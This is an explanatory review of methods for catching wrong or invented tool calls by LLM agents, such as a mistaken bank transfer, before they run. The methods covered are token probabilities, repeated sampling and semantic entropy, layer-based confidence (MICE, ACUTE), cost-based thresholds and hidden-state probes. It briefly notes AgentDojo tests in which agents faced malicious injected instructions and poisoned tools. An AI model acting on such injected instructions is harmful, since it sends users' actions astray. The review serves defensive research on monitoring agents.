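Changing the rule could reverse a result. For one Qwen model on the telecoms tasks, the mean over turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, and the first turn alone gave 0.23. For GPT-4o mini, using the least certain turn worked well on the shop tasks (0.72) and very badly on the telecoms tasks (0.24). Some of this is noise, since the airline set has only 50 tasks and GPT-4o mini succeeded at only 11% of the telecoms tasks. But a developer who picked a rule from one domain and used it in another could block the better calls.

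Token probabilities might still help identify a wrong call within a conversation before it runs, but Bouchard and Chauhan did not test this. They scored whole conversations after they had ended, and a conversation can fail because the agent never took a necessary action, which leaves no call to flag. Still, the single-turn results are not enough reason to rely on these scores in a long-running agent, especially since log-probabilities also came close to chance in a separate comparison of detectors on seven models.

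### When the model's probabilities are hidden

Ye and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters because the strongest closed models tend not to disclose token probabilities and the strongest open ones were too large for the team's hardware. Their results are directly relevant to small models that run on a phone or a company's own server. The size of the effect in larger models is an open question.

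A developer who cannot see a model's probabilities can compute substitutes with another model. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) gave an open-weight model, usually Qwen3-32B, the conversation and tool definitions that the agent received, followed by the call that the agent wrote. The open model computes the probability it would have given each token in the finished call, a technique called teacher forcing. The score uses only the tokens in the argument values.

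A second model's token probabilities measure how likely that model would have been to write the same call. They don't show how uncertain the agent was, even if it gave two account numbers similar probabilities.

Common values can get high probabilities whatever the customer asked for. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by running the open model again without the request and subtracting the second run's log-probabilities from the first's. Suppose the model gives £250 a probability of 0.95 with the request and 0.01 without it. The request has made that amount 95 times as likely, which is good evidence that it came from the customer. If the agent had written a round £100, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the request would have made it only 1.5 times as likely.

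On xLAM, a set of single-turn function calls, the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 across three models. That was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than the AUROC of the models' stated confidence. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.714 on one group of Berkeley tasks, but lowered it from 0.643 to 0.554 on a set of nested calls.

Teacher forcing takes fairly little compute because the second model scores the existing tokens without generating any. A 14-billion-parameter version came within 0.015 AUROC of the larger one and took a median of 123 to 159 milliseconds per call on one GPU. Zhao and colleagues point out that running the scoring at the same time as the tool removes this delay, and that their system lets a call through if the score arrives too late. Neither arrangement would suit a bank transfer, which has to wait for the score so that a bad call can be blocked.

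The researchers also found tasks on which a higher probability meant that a call was more likely to be wrong. This happens when the correct call needs an unusual value and the agent has written a common or default one. The second model rates the common value as more likely, so a detector that accepts calls with high probabilities lets the error through. Because a reversed score is worse than a weak one, Zhao and colleagues recommend checking the direction of the score on labelled calls for each kind of task before using it.

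Invented values remain difficult to detect. Teacher forcing had an AUROC of only 0.573 on a group of Berkeley tasks in which the benchmark's designers withheld a required argument, much as a customer might ask for a transfer without giving the account number. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to calls that can be judged from the call, the request and the schema. A transfer to a plausible account number that belongs to someone other than Maria falls outside that limit if only the bank's records show the error.

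## Sampling the same call several times

A developer who cannot see a model's token probabilities can still send it the same request several times and compare the calls it writes. If Maria's account number is in the conversation, the model will probably copy the same eight digits each time. If the number is missing and the model makes up a plausible one, the digits may change between attempts. The bank's software can read the extra calls and discard them without executing any.

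### Semantic entropy in question answering

The best-known version of this idea was developed for factual questions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

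Farquhar and colleagues group the answers by meaning rather than wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different text with the same meaning. A language model judges whether two answers entail each other, so that if either is true the other must be too. If they do, they go into the same group. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups, and is zero if they all mean the same thing.

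With ten answers per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and datasets. Entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.691.

That method does not address errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data. The researchers also withheld the reference passages that came with some questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. A tool call is closer to the easier case of answering with the passage, since the prompt contains the tool definitions and often the values.

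### From ten calls to one score

Suppose the customer has two saved payees called Maria, and the bank's software samples the next call ten times. Seven samples send £250 to account 20418837, two send it to the other Maria, and one calls `request_funds`. If p is a group's share of the samples, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups:

| Group | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to 20418837 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
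| Transfer to the other Maria | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| `request_funds` | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Ten equivalent calls would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30.

This is the discrete version of semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the samples. The standard version also uses token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled calls in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and uses them in place of the shares.

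A simpler score, self-consistency, is the share of samples in the largest group, here 0.7. It doesn't depend on how the other samples are distributed, so splits of 7/3 and 7/1/1/1 would also score 0.7, although their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94.

Neither score depends on which call the software is about to execute. Ye and colleagues take the proposed call from a separate run. If that run produced the `request_funds` call, the entropy of the ten samples would still be 0.80. A developer could instead count the samples that match the proposed call, which would give 7 out of 10 for the first transfer and 1 out of 10 for `request_funds`.

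### Which calls count as the same

Grouping by entailment works badly for calls. When Ye and colleagues tried it on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on the combined tasks was 0.60, compared with 0.75 when they grouped only calls with identical text. Grouping by entailment also added hours of processing. Entailment is a relation between statements, whereas two calls are equivalent if they pass the same values to the same function.

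*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on code. Their entailment model put nearly all the programs written for a task into a single group, even when the programs did different things. The entropy was therefore close to zero for both correct and incorrect programs, and on Python tasks its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 for all but one model.

Exact text matching has the opposite fault. It would put these two calls into separate groups:

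`transfer_funds(account="20418837", amount=250)`

`transfer_funds(amount=250, account='20418837')`

To avoid this, Ye and colleagues compare syntax trees, which the benchmark also uses to check answers. Argument order and quotation marks then make no difference, so both calls fall into one group. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) sort the argument names in JSON calls alphabetically before comparing the text. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) had already suggested computing entropy over groups of equivalent calls, but did not test this, because its tools were simple to call.

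Syntax trees still compare the values literally. Two transfers with the payment references "Rent for May" and "May rent" would count as different calls.

### How well the entropy ranks calls

The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy with ten samples, averaged over Ye and colleagues' eight models. The last column repeats the AUROC of the sum of the negative log-probabilities, which needs only one call.

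| Tasks | Entropy, exact text | Entropy, syntax trees | Sum from one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Multiple | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Parallel | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| All four combined | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| All four plus Irrelevance | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Syntax trees raised the AUROC on the combined tasks from 0.72 to 0.74. The median change across models was positive in nine of the ten sets and combinations that Ye and colleagues tested, but statistically significant only on Parallel tasks.

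The sum had the higher median in all ten comparisons with syntax-tree entropy. The difference was significant only for the two combinations that included Irrelevance errors, where the model should have made no call. On one of these, Simple plus Irrelevance, the sum did better for every model. The samples there may have differed little because only one tool was available.

Entropy is more competitive for picking out the riskiest calls. When the software withheld up to 30% of outputs on the combined tasks, syntax-tree entropy achieved 0.43 of the possible error reduction, slightly more than the ordinary sum and slightly less than the sum over meaningful tokens. But on a measure that covers every threshold, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one, entropy scored 0.52 and the sum 0.37. Ties probably explain much of this gap. Entropy is zero whenever all ten samples agree, so it cannot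 rank the many calls with zero entropy by risk.

### Why a wrong call often repeats

Sampling reveals an error only if the model writes something different on another attempt. This is less likely in function calls, where the average token probability is 0.97, than in answers to general-knowledge questions, where it is 0.71. Ye and colleagues found that ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups for function calls and 6.4 for the questions.

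For the sculpture call with the unwanted argument `year=1882`, for example, every sample matched the original wrong call except for differences in quotation marks. Grouping the samples by syntax tree removes those differences, so the entropy is zero. The call therefore looks as safe as possible, even though the model gave `year` a lower probability than most of the other tokens.

Suppose a call contains one wrong token, to which the model gave a probability of 0.95, and no other token is in doubt. The chance that all ten samples repeat the error, and so show no disagreement, is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The token probabilities of a single call include the exact 0.95, which sampling can only estimate roughly.

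Sampling has a clearer advantage over token probabilities in prose than in function calls, which have few alternative phrasings. In prose, a low token probability may reflect only a choice between two phrasings, and grouping the samples by meaning removes that uncertainty.

### Higher temperature and more samples

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, makes the samples differ more. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely.

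The second and third columns of this table apply that formula to the wrong token, which has probability 0.95, and assume that only one other token is possible. The last column gives Ye and colleagues' measurements for syntax-tree entropy with ten samples.

| Temperature | Probability of the wrong token | Chance that all ten samples repeat it | Change in AUROC on the combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
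| 0.5 | 0.997 | 97% | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 60% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 27% | +0.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.81 | 13% | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0.73 | 4% | −0.01 |

A temperature of 1.5 raised the AUROC to 0.78, the same as for the sum over meaningful tokens. Higher temperatures removed the gain, probably because the samples then varied even when the call was correct.

Drawing more samples also helped. At temperature 1.0, 30 samples raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77, and 40 did no better. Five samples lowered it to 0.71.

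When the Irrelevance errors were included, entropy reached 0.75 with the higher temperature and 0.76 with 30 samples, both below the sum's 0.78. Ye and colleagues varied only one setting at a time. They also compared the settings on the benchmark itself, so a developer would need to find the best temperature again for other tools.

### What the extra samples cost

On a machine with four A100 GPUs, Ye and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to generate one output per request for all eight models, and three hours to generate ten. The ten samples took only about 4.5 times as long, presumably because the server could process many of them at the same time. A developer who pays per generated token would still pay for all ten.

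The extra sampling recurs at every step, so an agent that makes 20 calls in a task would need 200 additional samples. The bank could reduce this number by drawing extra samples only when the model proposes a `transfer_funds` call.

Repeated sampling may be easier to justify for a closed model, where token scores, which take less computation, are unavailable. Discrete entropy and self-consistency use only the text of the samples. With syntax-tree grouping, both had an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined tasks, the same as the version that uses token probabilities. With exact text matching, both fell to 0.72, so the grouping method mattered more than the formula. These figures come from small open-weight models and may not hold for a large closed one.

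A trained classifier can also use the differences between samples. Broecker and colleagues' text-only filter converts each sampled call into a vector of numbers and measures how far apart the vectors are. For the Llama model, it improved the score on seven of eight test sets, but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.685 on Simple Python requests.

The filter often made a bigger difference as the number of samples rose from two to five. Part of the increase came from a falling baseline, because Broecker and colleagues counted a set of samples as correct only if every call in it was correct. On some test sets, the filter's larger gain only offset the lower baseline, so the score with the filter stayed about the same.

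### Results that conflict

Sampling did much better in Healy and colleagues' experiments, where it served as a baseline for their probe. They drew three samples per request and tried two ways of comparing them. One checked whether the function names and arguments agreed, and the other measured the cosine similarity of the calls. The two methods gave almost the same results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
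|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.44–0.45 | 0.94 |

When the samples disagreed, the call was nearly always wrong. Checking for disagreement missed the wrong calls that the model repeated consistently, which were more than half of all wrong calls on Qwen-7B.

For a detector that only flags a call or lets it through, the AUROC is the average of the recall and one minus the false alarm rate. These results therefore correspond to AUROCs of about 0.90, 0.87 and 0.72.

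In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per request on the same public dataset and found almost no signal in how far the samples agreed. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.51 on four of the five models they report, which is no better than guessing, even though three of the four authors had also worked on the earlier paper.

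On the fifth model, Gemma 4 2B, it was 0.18, because the wrong calls were usually more consistent than the correct ones. Noël and colleagues list this result as 0.820 after reversing the score so that agreement counts as a warning. As with Zhao and colleagues' score, a developer would need labelled calls to find out which way to read the score.

The two papers used different models, numbers of samples and labelling methods, any of which could contribute to the conflict. The earlier results are also inconsistent with each other. A detector with no false alarms errs only by missing wrong calls, so the Llama figures imply that about 24% of the calls were wrong. But in Healy and colleagues' results for their probe on the same model, 43% of calls (1,036 of 2,411) were counted as wrong. The baseline and the probe may therefore have been tested on different sets of calls.

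Bhandari and Lingthep's results fall between these extremes. They tested three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. At each step they compared the agent's call with three more samples. When the agent was not under attack, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.68 on the three models. The average log-probability of the call's tokens did better on all three, with 0.72, 0.80 and 0.73. The self-consistency score is also coarse, because with four samples the largest group of matching calls can contain only one, two, three or four.

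When the researchers added malicious instructions or poisoned tools, sampling's AUROC stayed between about 0.65 and 0.75 across all the attacks and models.

### When different calls are both correct

Disagreement between samples does not always indicate an error. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 tasks ten times each, with simulated tools for contacts, calendars, email and similar services. The sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments agreed less, with an average of 0.69.

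Only consistency in the choice of tools predicted success. Where tool sequences were most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were least consistent. Agreement on arguments had no significant relationship with correctness. The models varied the wording of search queries and messages and the format of dates, but these changes rarely affected the outcome.

A detector that treats every difference in arguments as a warning would raise many false alarms on such tasks. The bank could ignore the wording of a payment reference and group transfers only by account and amount, where any difference matters.

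Disagreement between samples can also show that the request is unclear. Yagubyan found that agreement on arguments was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks and 0.72 on the others. If the samples are split between two saved payees called Maria, it is useful to ask the customer which one to pay.

When an argument contains code, such as a database query, literal comparison fails because two different queries can return the same result. Bouchard and colleagues instead asked a language model whether two pieces of code would always produce the same output, grouped the equivalent ones, and computed the entropy over the groups. On Python tasks, this gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 across five models, while the best token-probability score reached 0.80. Methods using this kind of grouping ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Programs can differ in many more ways than a short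 list of arguments can, which gives sampling more differences to detect. Five samples were nearly as good as ten in most cases, although each comparison required another call to the judging model.

Agreement between whole runs can also help predict success if the measure allows for harmless differences. *GraphACM* (2026) compares ten runs of the same task by three newer models on three agent benchmarks. A graph-based measure of how consistent the actions were predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.632 for discrete semantic entropy. The comparison needs ten completed runs, so a bank could use it before a real transfer only by first running the agent with simulated tools.

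## Confidence from intermediate layers and a threshold set by cost

Sampling produces several versions of a call by running the model several times. A single run also contains several versions, because software can turn the model's intermediate layers into text as well as its last one. MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), an early method for tool calls that Subramani and colleagues published in April 2025, uses these versions to estimate the probability that a call is correct. The agent then executes the call only if that probability is high enough, given the harm a wrong call would do.

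### Turning each layer into text

The three Llama 3 models in the study have 28 or 32 layers, and each layer revises the hidden state it receives from the one before. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then writes the token with the highest score. Hidden states from earlier layers have the same length, so the same matrix can turn them into scores too, a technique called the logit lens.

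For layer i and position t in the call, MICE picks

yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = the token with the highest score in hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ W

where hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ is layer i's hidden state at the previous position and W is the output matrix. At each position, the hidden state reflects the request and the tokens the model actually wrote earlier in the call. The result for layer 20 is therefore not the call the model would have written if it had only 20 layers. It is a string of the same length as the real call, made of layer 20's best guess at each position.

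Subramani and colleagues show what this produces when a user asks for the date exactly one year after October 15, 2022:

| Layer | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | Fragments of code and of several languages |
| 25 | Pieces of the request, such as "after October" |
| 31 | A rough `add date` action with the date 2022-10-15, but no number of days |
| 32 (final) | `add_date` with the date 2022-10-15 and 365 days |

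MICE next measures how similar each layer's string is to the final call. It uses BERTScore, which runs both strings through a separate language model, matches up their tokens and scores how close they are in meaning. A 32-layer model yields 31 similarities. BERTScore worked significantly better than comparing the layers' probabilities directly.

The last input is the raw confidence, the product of the token probabilities. Like Ye and colleagues' restricted score, it leaves out tokens used only for formatting.

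A small classifier, trained on calls with known answers, turns these 32 numbers into a probability that the call is correct. Subramani and colleagues tried a logistic regression and a random forest. The logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. The random forest averages the results of 1,000 decision trees, each of which sorts calls by a series of cut-offs, such as whether the similarity at layer 28 is above a certain value.

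### Late changes as a sign of doubt

MICE is based on the idea that a call which changes sharply in the last few layers is less trustworthy than one which took shape gradually, even if the final token probabilities are the same. Suppose the bank's model writes a `transfer_funds` call. Under this hypothesis, the call is more trustworthy if the layers from about the middle onwards move steadily towards it. If they point to `request_funds` until the last two layers, the model may have failed to converge on one tool.

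A late change could also mean that the request was difficult. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) interprets tokens whose predictions settle only in deep layers as needing more computation. In the date example, the correct number, 365, appears only in the final layer. MICE does not assume either interpretation, because its classifier learns from labelled calls whether a late change makes an error more or less likely.

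### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a call is correct. Count a correct call that runs as worth 1, a call that does not run as worth 0, and a wrong call that runs as costing L. The expected value of executing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − (1 − p)L

Since withholding is worth 0, the agent should execute only if p is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

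p > L / (1 + L)

Subramani and colleagues test three values of L, which they call low, medium and high risk. For a call with 85% confidence, the rule gives:

| Cost of a wrong call (L) | Threshold | Expected value of executing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 (low risk) | 0.10 | 0.85 − 0.15 × 1/9 = 0.83 | Execute |
| 1 (medium risk) | 0.50 | 0.85 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70 | Execute |
| 9 (high risk) | 0.90 | 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.50 | Withhold |

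The bank could therefore run a balance enquiry and hold back a transfer at the same level of confidence.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents that query medical databases and attributes it to Chow (1970). A developer who finds it hard to put a number on L can work backwards from a confidence threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only above a stated confidence t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. A bank that requires 75% confidence before a transfer is in effect treating a wrong transfer as three times as bad as a correct one is good.

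Giving inaction a value of 0 is a simplification. In general, the threshold is B / (A + B), where A is the gain from running a correct call instead of withholding it, and B is the gain from withholding a wrong call instead of running it. Suppose a blocked transfer makes a customer miss a rent payment, so withholding a correct call has a value of −1. A is then 2, B is still 9, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 9/11, or about 0.82. The call with 85% confidence should now run, because its expected value is still −0.50, while withholding it has an expected value of −0.85.

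Costs also depend on the call's arguments, as Subramani and colleagues note, so a £5 transfer and a £5,000 transfer should not share a threshold. A third option is to ask a person, which has its own cost. *CATWAY* (2026) compares this cost with the costs of executing and refusing in decisions by robots.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept giving wrong answers to difficult questions even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the possible reward. This is a reason to apply the threshold in the software around the model instead of telling the model the penalty and letting it decide.

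### Why calibration matters for the threshold

The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that gives every correct output 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. It ranks outputs perfectly, so its AUROC is 1.0. At a threshold of 0.5 it makes every decision correctly, but at 0.9 it withholds every output.

Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence when L is large. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* gives the expected loss from a decision on the wrong side of the threshold as (1 + L) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. At L = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so if the true probability is 0.85 and the detector reports 0.95, the agent executes the call and loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 on average. At L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the agent would execute the call at either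 probability and the detector's error has no effect.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that calibrated confidence is hard to obtain in tool use. An agent can be overconfident that it should call a tool and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse, so one correction cannot fix both.

### How MICE performed

Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on a synthetic dataset of requests for 50 APIs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, generated the reference calls using feedback from running them. The researchers trained the classifiers on 1,500 examples, 30 for each API, and used 750 others for the final test. Each prompt to the Llama models included eight similar solved examples before the request. A call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some harmless differences probably counted as errors.

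The researchers compared MICE with the raw confidence and two strong methods that recalibrate it. Histogram regression sorts the training calls into 25 bins by raw confidence. If 40% of the training calls in a bin were correct, every new call in that bin gets a confidence of 40%. Kernel regression does much the same but uses a smooth curve instead of bins.

Expected tool-calling utility is the average value per request when the agent follows the cost-based threshold. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, and the last column shows the utility averaged over all thresholds. Calibration error is a smoothed version of the measure based on groups of calls.

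| Source of confidence | Calibration error | L = 1/9 | L = 1 | L = 9 | All thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 | 0.001 |
| Histogram regression | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| Kernel regression | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |

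Raw confidence was much too high. On the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, it scored −1.528 at L = 9. To lose that much, the agent must have executed wrong calls on at least 17% of all requests, each with a raw confidence above 90%. Ye and colleagues found the reverse on their benchmark, where the product of the token probabilities was too low, so a correction made for one model and set of tools may not suit another.

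Recalibration prevented the losses, largely by withholding calls. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes both recalibration methods as collapsing towards the base rate, meaning they give nearly every call the same middling confidence. At L = 9, both scored 0.000 on all three models, the same score an agent that never acts would get.

MICE's calibration error was not significantly different from that of these methods, but it had the advantage of more spread-out confidences, which let the agent run some calls and hold back others. At L = 1, the random forest was significantly better than kernel regression on all three models and significantly better than histogram regression on two. It was significantly better than both methods on two models at L = 9 and on none at L = 1/9.

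The gains are real but small in absolute terms. Several methods tie at 0.356 in the low-risk column, which is what executing every call would score if about 42% of the calls were correct. A perfect detector would then score 0.42 at every risk level. The random forest reached about a quarter of that at L = 1 and about 6% at L = 9. At L = 9, the agent avoids harm mainly by running very few calls. Its score of 0.024 over 750 requests totals 18, which it could reach with, for example, 27 correct calls and one wrong one.

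### What the layers add

The raw confidence is the most important single input. It was about three times as important as any other in the random forest, and twice as important in the logistic regression. The layers taken together can still be more informative, as the utility over all thresholds shows:

| Model | Best method using only raw confidence | Random forest, layers only | Random forest, both |
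|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

On the smallest model, adding the raw confidence to the layers made no difference to this score.

These results do not settle whether late changes signal doubt. The learned weights show no clear pattern across layers, and the intermediate text was only slightly more similar to the final call when that call was correct, and only at some layers. When Subramani and colleagues gave the random forest the raw confidence and only the first or second half of the layers, the second half did better on two models and slightly worse on the third. The intermediate text evidently contains some useful information, but the experiments do not show that the proposed mechanism is the reason it helps.

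BERTScore may also be poorly suited to detecting the errors a bank cares about most. It compares whole strings, so a late change to one digit of an account number would probably lower the similarity score far less than a change of tool would.

### Tools the classifier has not seen

A bank that adds a tool will have no labelled calls for it at first. To simulate this, the researchers trained 50 versions of each MICE classifier, each on 49 of the 50 APIs, and tested each version on the API left out of its training data. The kernel regression, by contrast, had training examples for every API. The table shows the utility averaged over all thresholds.

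| Model | Kernel regression | MICE random forest | Same, on unseen APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

On unseen APIs, MICE lost its advantage and was statistically indistinguishable from the recalibration methods. The average score doesn't show that, at high risk (L = 9), the random forest did slightly worse than never executing any call. It scored −0.016, −0.008 and −0.068 on the three models, while the logistic regression scored 0.000 on all three. For a new tool that moves money, the evidence favours holding calls for review until the bank has labelled some.

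A few hundred training examples may be enough. With 300, the random forest already did better than kernel regression trained on all 1,500, but kernel regression was the better choice with 150 or fewer.

### A faster version

MICE is slow to run because the BERTScore model has to process the text of each intermediate layer for every call. In the ACUTE paper, Subramani and colleagues estimate that this takes 40 to 50 times as long as writing the call if the agent's model is about the same size as the BERTScore model. The ratio would be lower for a larger agent model.

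ACUTE skips the text and works directly on the hidden states, as later probes also do. The version closest to MICE averages each layer's hidden states over the call and measures how similar each average is to the final layer's. Another version compresses each layer's average to 20 numbers and gives them all to a random forest. Running the trained forest takes 0.00007 seconds per call.

The researchers also changed the metric so that withholding a call can have a value other than 0. The new score compares the value of a detector's decisions with that of a perfect detector, which scores 1. A detector that gets every decision wrong scores 0. Because withholding a wrong call earns credit, these scores are not comparable with the utilities above. The results below are averages over six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on APIGen, a public set of function calls.

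| Source of confidence | Calibration error | L below 0.5 | L from 0.5 to 2 | L above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Histogram regression | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ACUTE, similarity to the final layer | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| ACUTE, 20 numbers per layer | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Raw confidence did worst at low risk this time because it was too low and held back correct calls. The version with 20 numbers per layer made the best decisions in every column, even though its calibration error was higher than histogram regression's. On one Gemma model, it did better with 25 training examples than either recalibration method did with 1,000. That is encouraging for developers with few labelled calls, but the experiment did not test tools missing from the training data.

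### A filter with one fixed penalty

In July 2026, Broecker and colleagues used repeated calls to build an "I Don't Know" filter, which applies the same reasoning with a single penalty. Their score is (C − I) / N, where C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect calls among N requests. This is the average utility at L = 1.

Whether a detector is worth using can depend on the choice of L. Of the 100 hand-checked transfers from the first section, 90 are correct. Without a detector, the bank executes all 100. The detector flags 8 of the 10 wrong transfers and 9 of the 90 correct ones, and the bank withholds all 17.

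| | Correct calls run | Wrong calls run | Total value at L = 1 | Total value at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| With the detector | 81 | 2 | 79 | 63 |

At L = 1 the detector does slightly more harm than good, and at L = 9 it is very valuable.

Broecker and colleagues also use a random forest, but they choose the threshold by trying different values on the training data and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities. However, a developer with a different L has to search again, whereas calibrated confidences work with any L.

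The training data came from four sets of the Berkeley benchmark. For each item, GPT-4.1 mini wrote five new questions that the same tools and reference calls would answer. The researchers tested the filter on the original questions from those four sets and on four other sets. The table gives the scores for the Llama model, using every type of feature.

| Test set | Reworded for training? | No filter | With filter |
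|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python | Yes | 0.710 | 0.743 |
| Multiple | Yes | 0.700 | 0.760 |
| Parallel | Yes | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Parallel-Multiple | Yes | 0.320 | 0.490 |
| APIGen | No | 0.342 | 0.541 |
| Irrelevance | No | 0.025 | 0.229 |
| Simple JavaScript | No | 0.280 | 0.380 |
| Simple Java | No | −0.100 | −0.010 |

Overlap between training and test items could have inflated the first four results. The gains on the other four sets are at least as large overall, which suggests the filter did not simply memorize the items. A filter trained on one model's calls also worked on another's, though usually slightly less well.

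A score at a single penalty leaves out information a bank would need. If the model made a call for every APIGen request, a score of 0.342 means 671 of every 1,000 results were correct and 329 were wrong. The filter could have raised the score to 0.541 by stopping 199 wrong results and no correct ones, or by stopping all 329 wrong results and 130 correct ones. At a penalty of L = 9, the score would be −0.499 in the first case and 0.541 in the second. Broecker and colleagues say users can change the penalty, but they report results only for a penalty of 1.

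The filter also shares the weaknesses of repeated sampling. When asked for the average of a list of decimal numbers, a model wrote a call with a list of whole numbers all five times, and the filter let it through. Harmless differences, such as `3x^2` versus `3*x^2`, can cause false alarms.

### A budget for false alarms

Some developers may find it easier to say how many correct calls they are willing to block than how bad a wrong call would be. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold this way, at the point where the detector blocks 5% of necessary calls. This requires only examples of requests that require a tool, not labelled errors.

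T-Lens looks for calls made when none of the available tools can serve the request. It runs a method related to the logit lens in reverse to turn words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable", and their opposites, into a direction in the hidden state. One part of this direction reflects the model's uncertainty, and another reflects whether the tool fits. T-Lens measures the hidden state along both parts and adds the average entropy of the model's token probabilities.

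With the threshold set to block 5% of necessary calls on the Berkeley tasks, T-Lens stopped 52% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 35% for entropy alone. A model's confidence that it needs a tool can be high even when no suitable tool is available, so measures of uncertainty miss some inappropriate calls. T-Lens did less well on MetaTool, a benchmark about choosing plugins, where it stopped 17%. It does not judge arguments, so it is not designed to catch an invented account number passed to a suitable tool.

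Even with a fixed budget, the detector can do more harm than good if inappropriate calls are rare. If 10% of calls are inappropriate, then out of 1,000 calls the detector stops 52 inappropriate ones and blocks 45 necessary ones, which is worthwhile if L is above about 0.9. If only 1% are inappropriate, it stops about 5 and blocks about 50, so L must be above 9.5 for the bank to benefit.

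## Amazon's probe on the final layer

MICE compares the text of up to 31 intermediate layers with the finished call. In January 2026, Healy and three colleagues at Amazon described a simpler probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states from the final layer alone. The classifier rates each call as soon as the model has written it. They report accuracy of up to 86.4% on three open-weight models, but their detailed results are weaker than that figure suggests.

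### Labels from the model's own mistakes

To train the classifier, the researchers needed many calls labeled as correct or hallucinated. They took requests from Glaive Function Calling v2, a public dataset of conversations with a reference call for each request, and used software to label the calls.

Suppose a conversation asks for the price of an £80 coat after a 15% discount, and the reference call is `calculate_discount(price=80, percent=15)`. The labelling has three steps:

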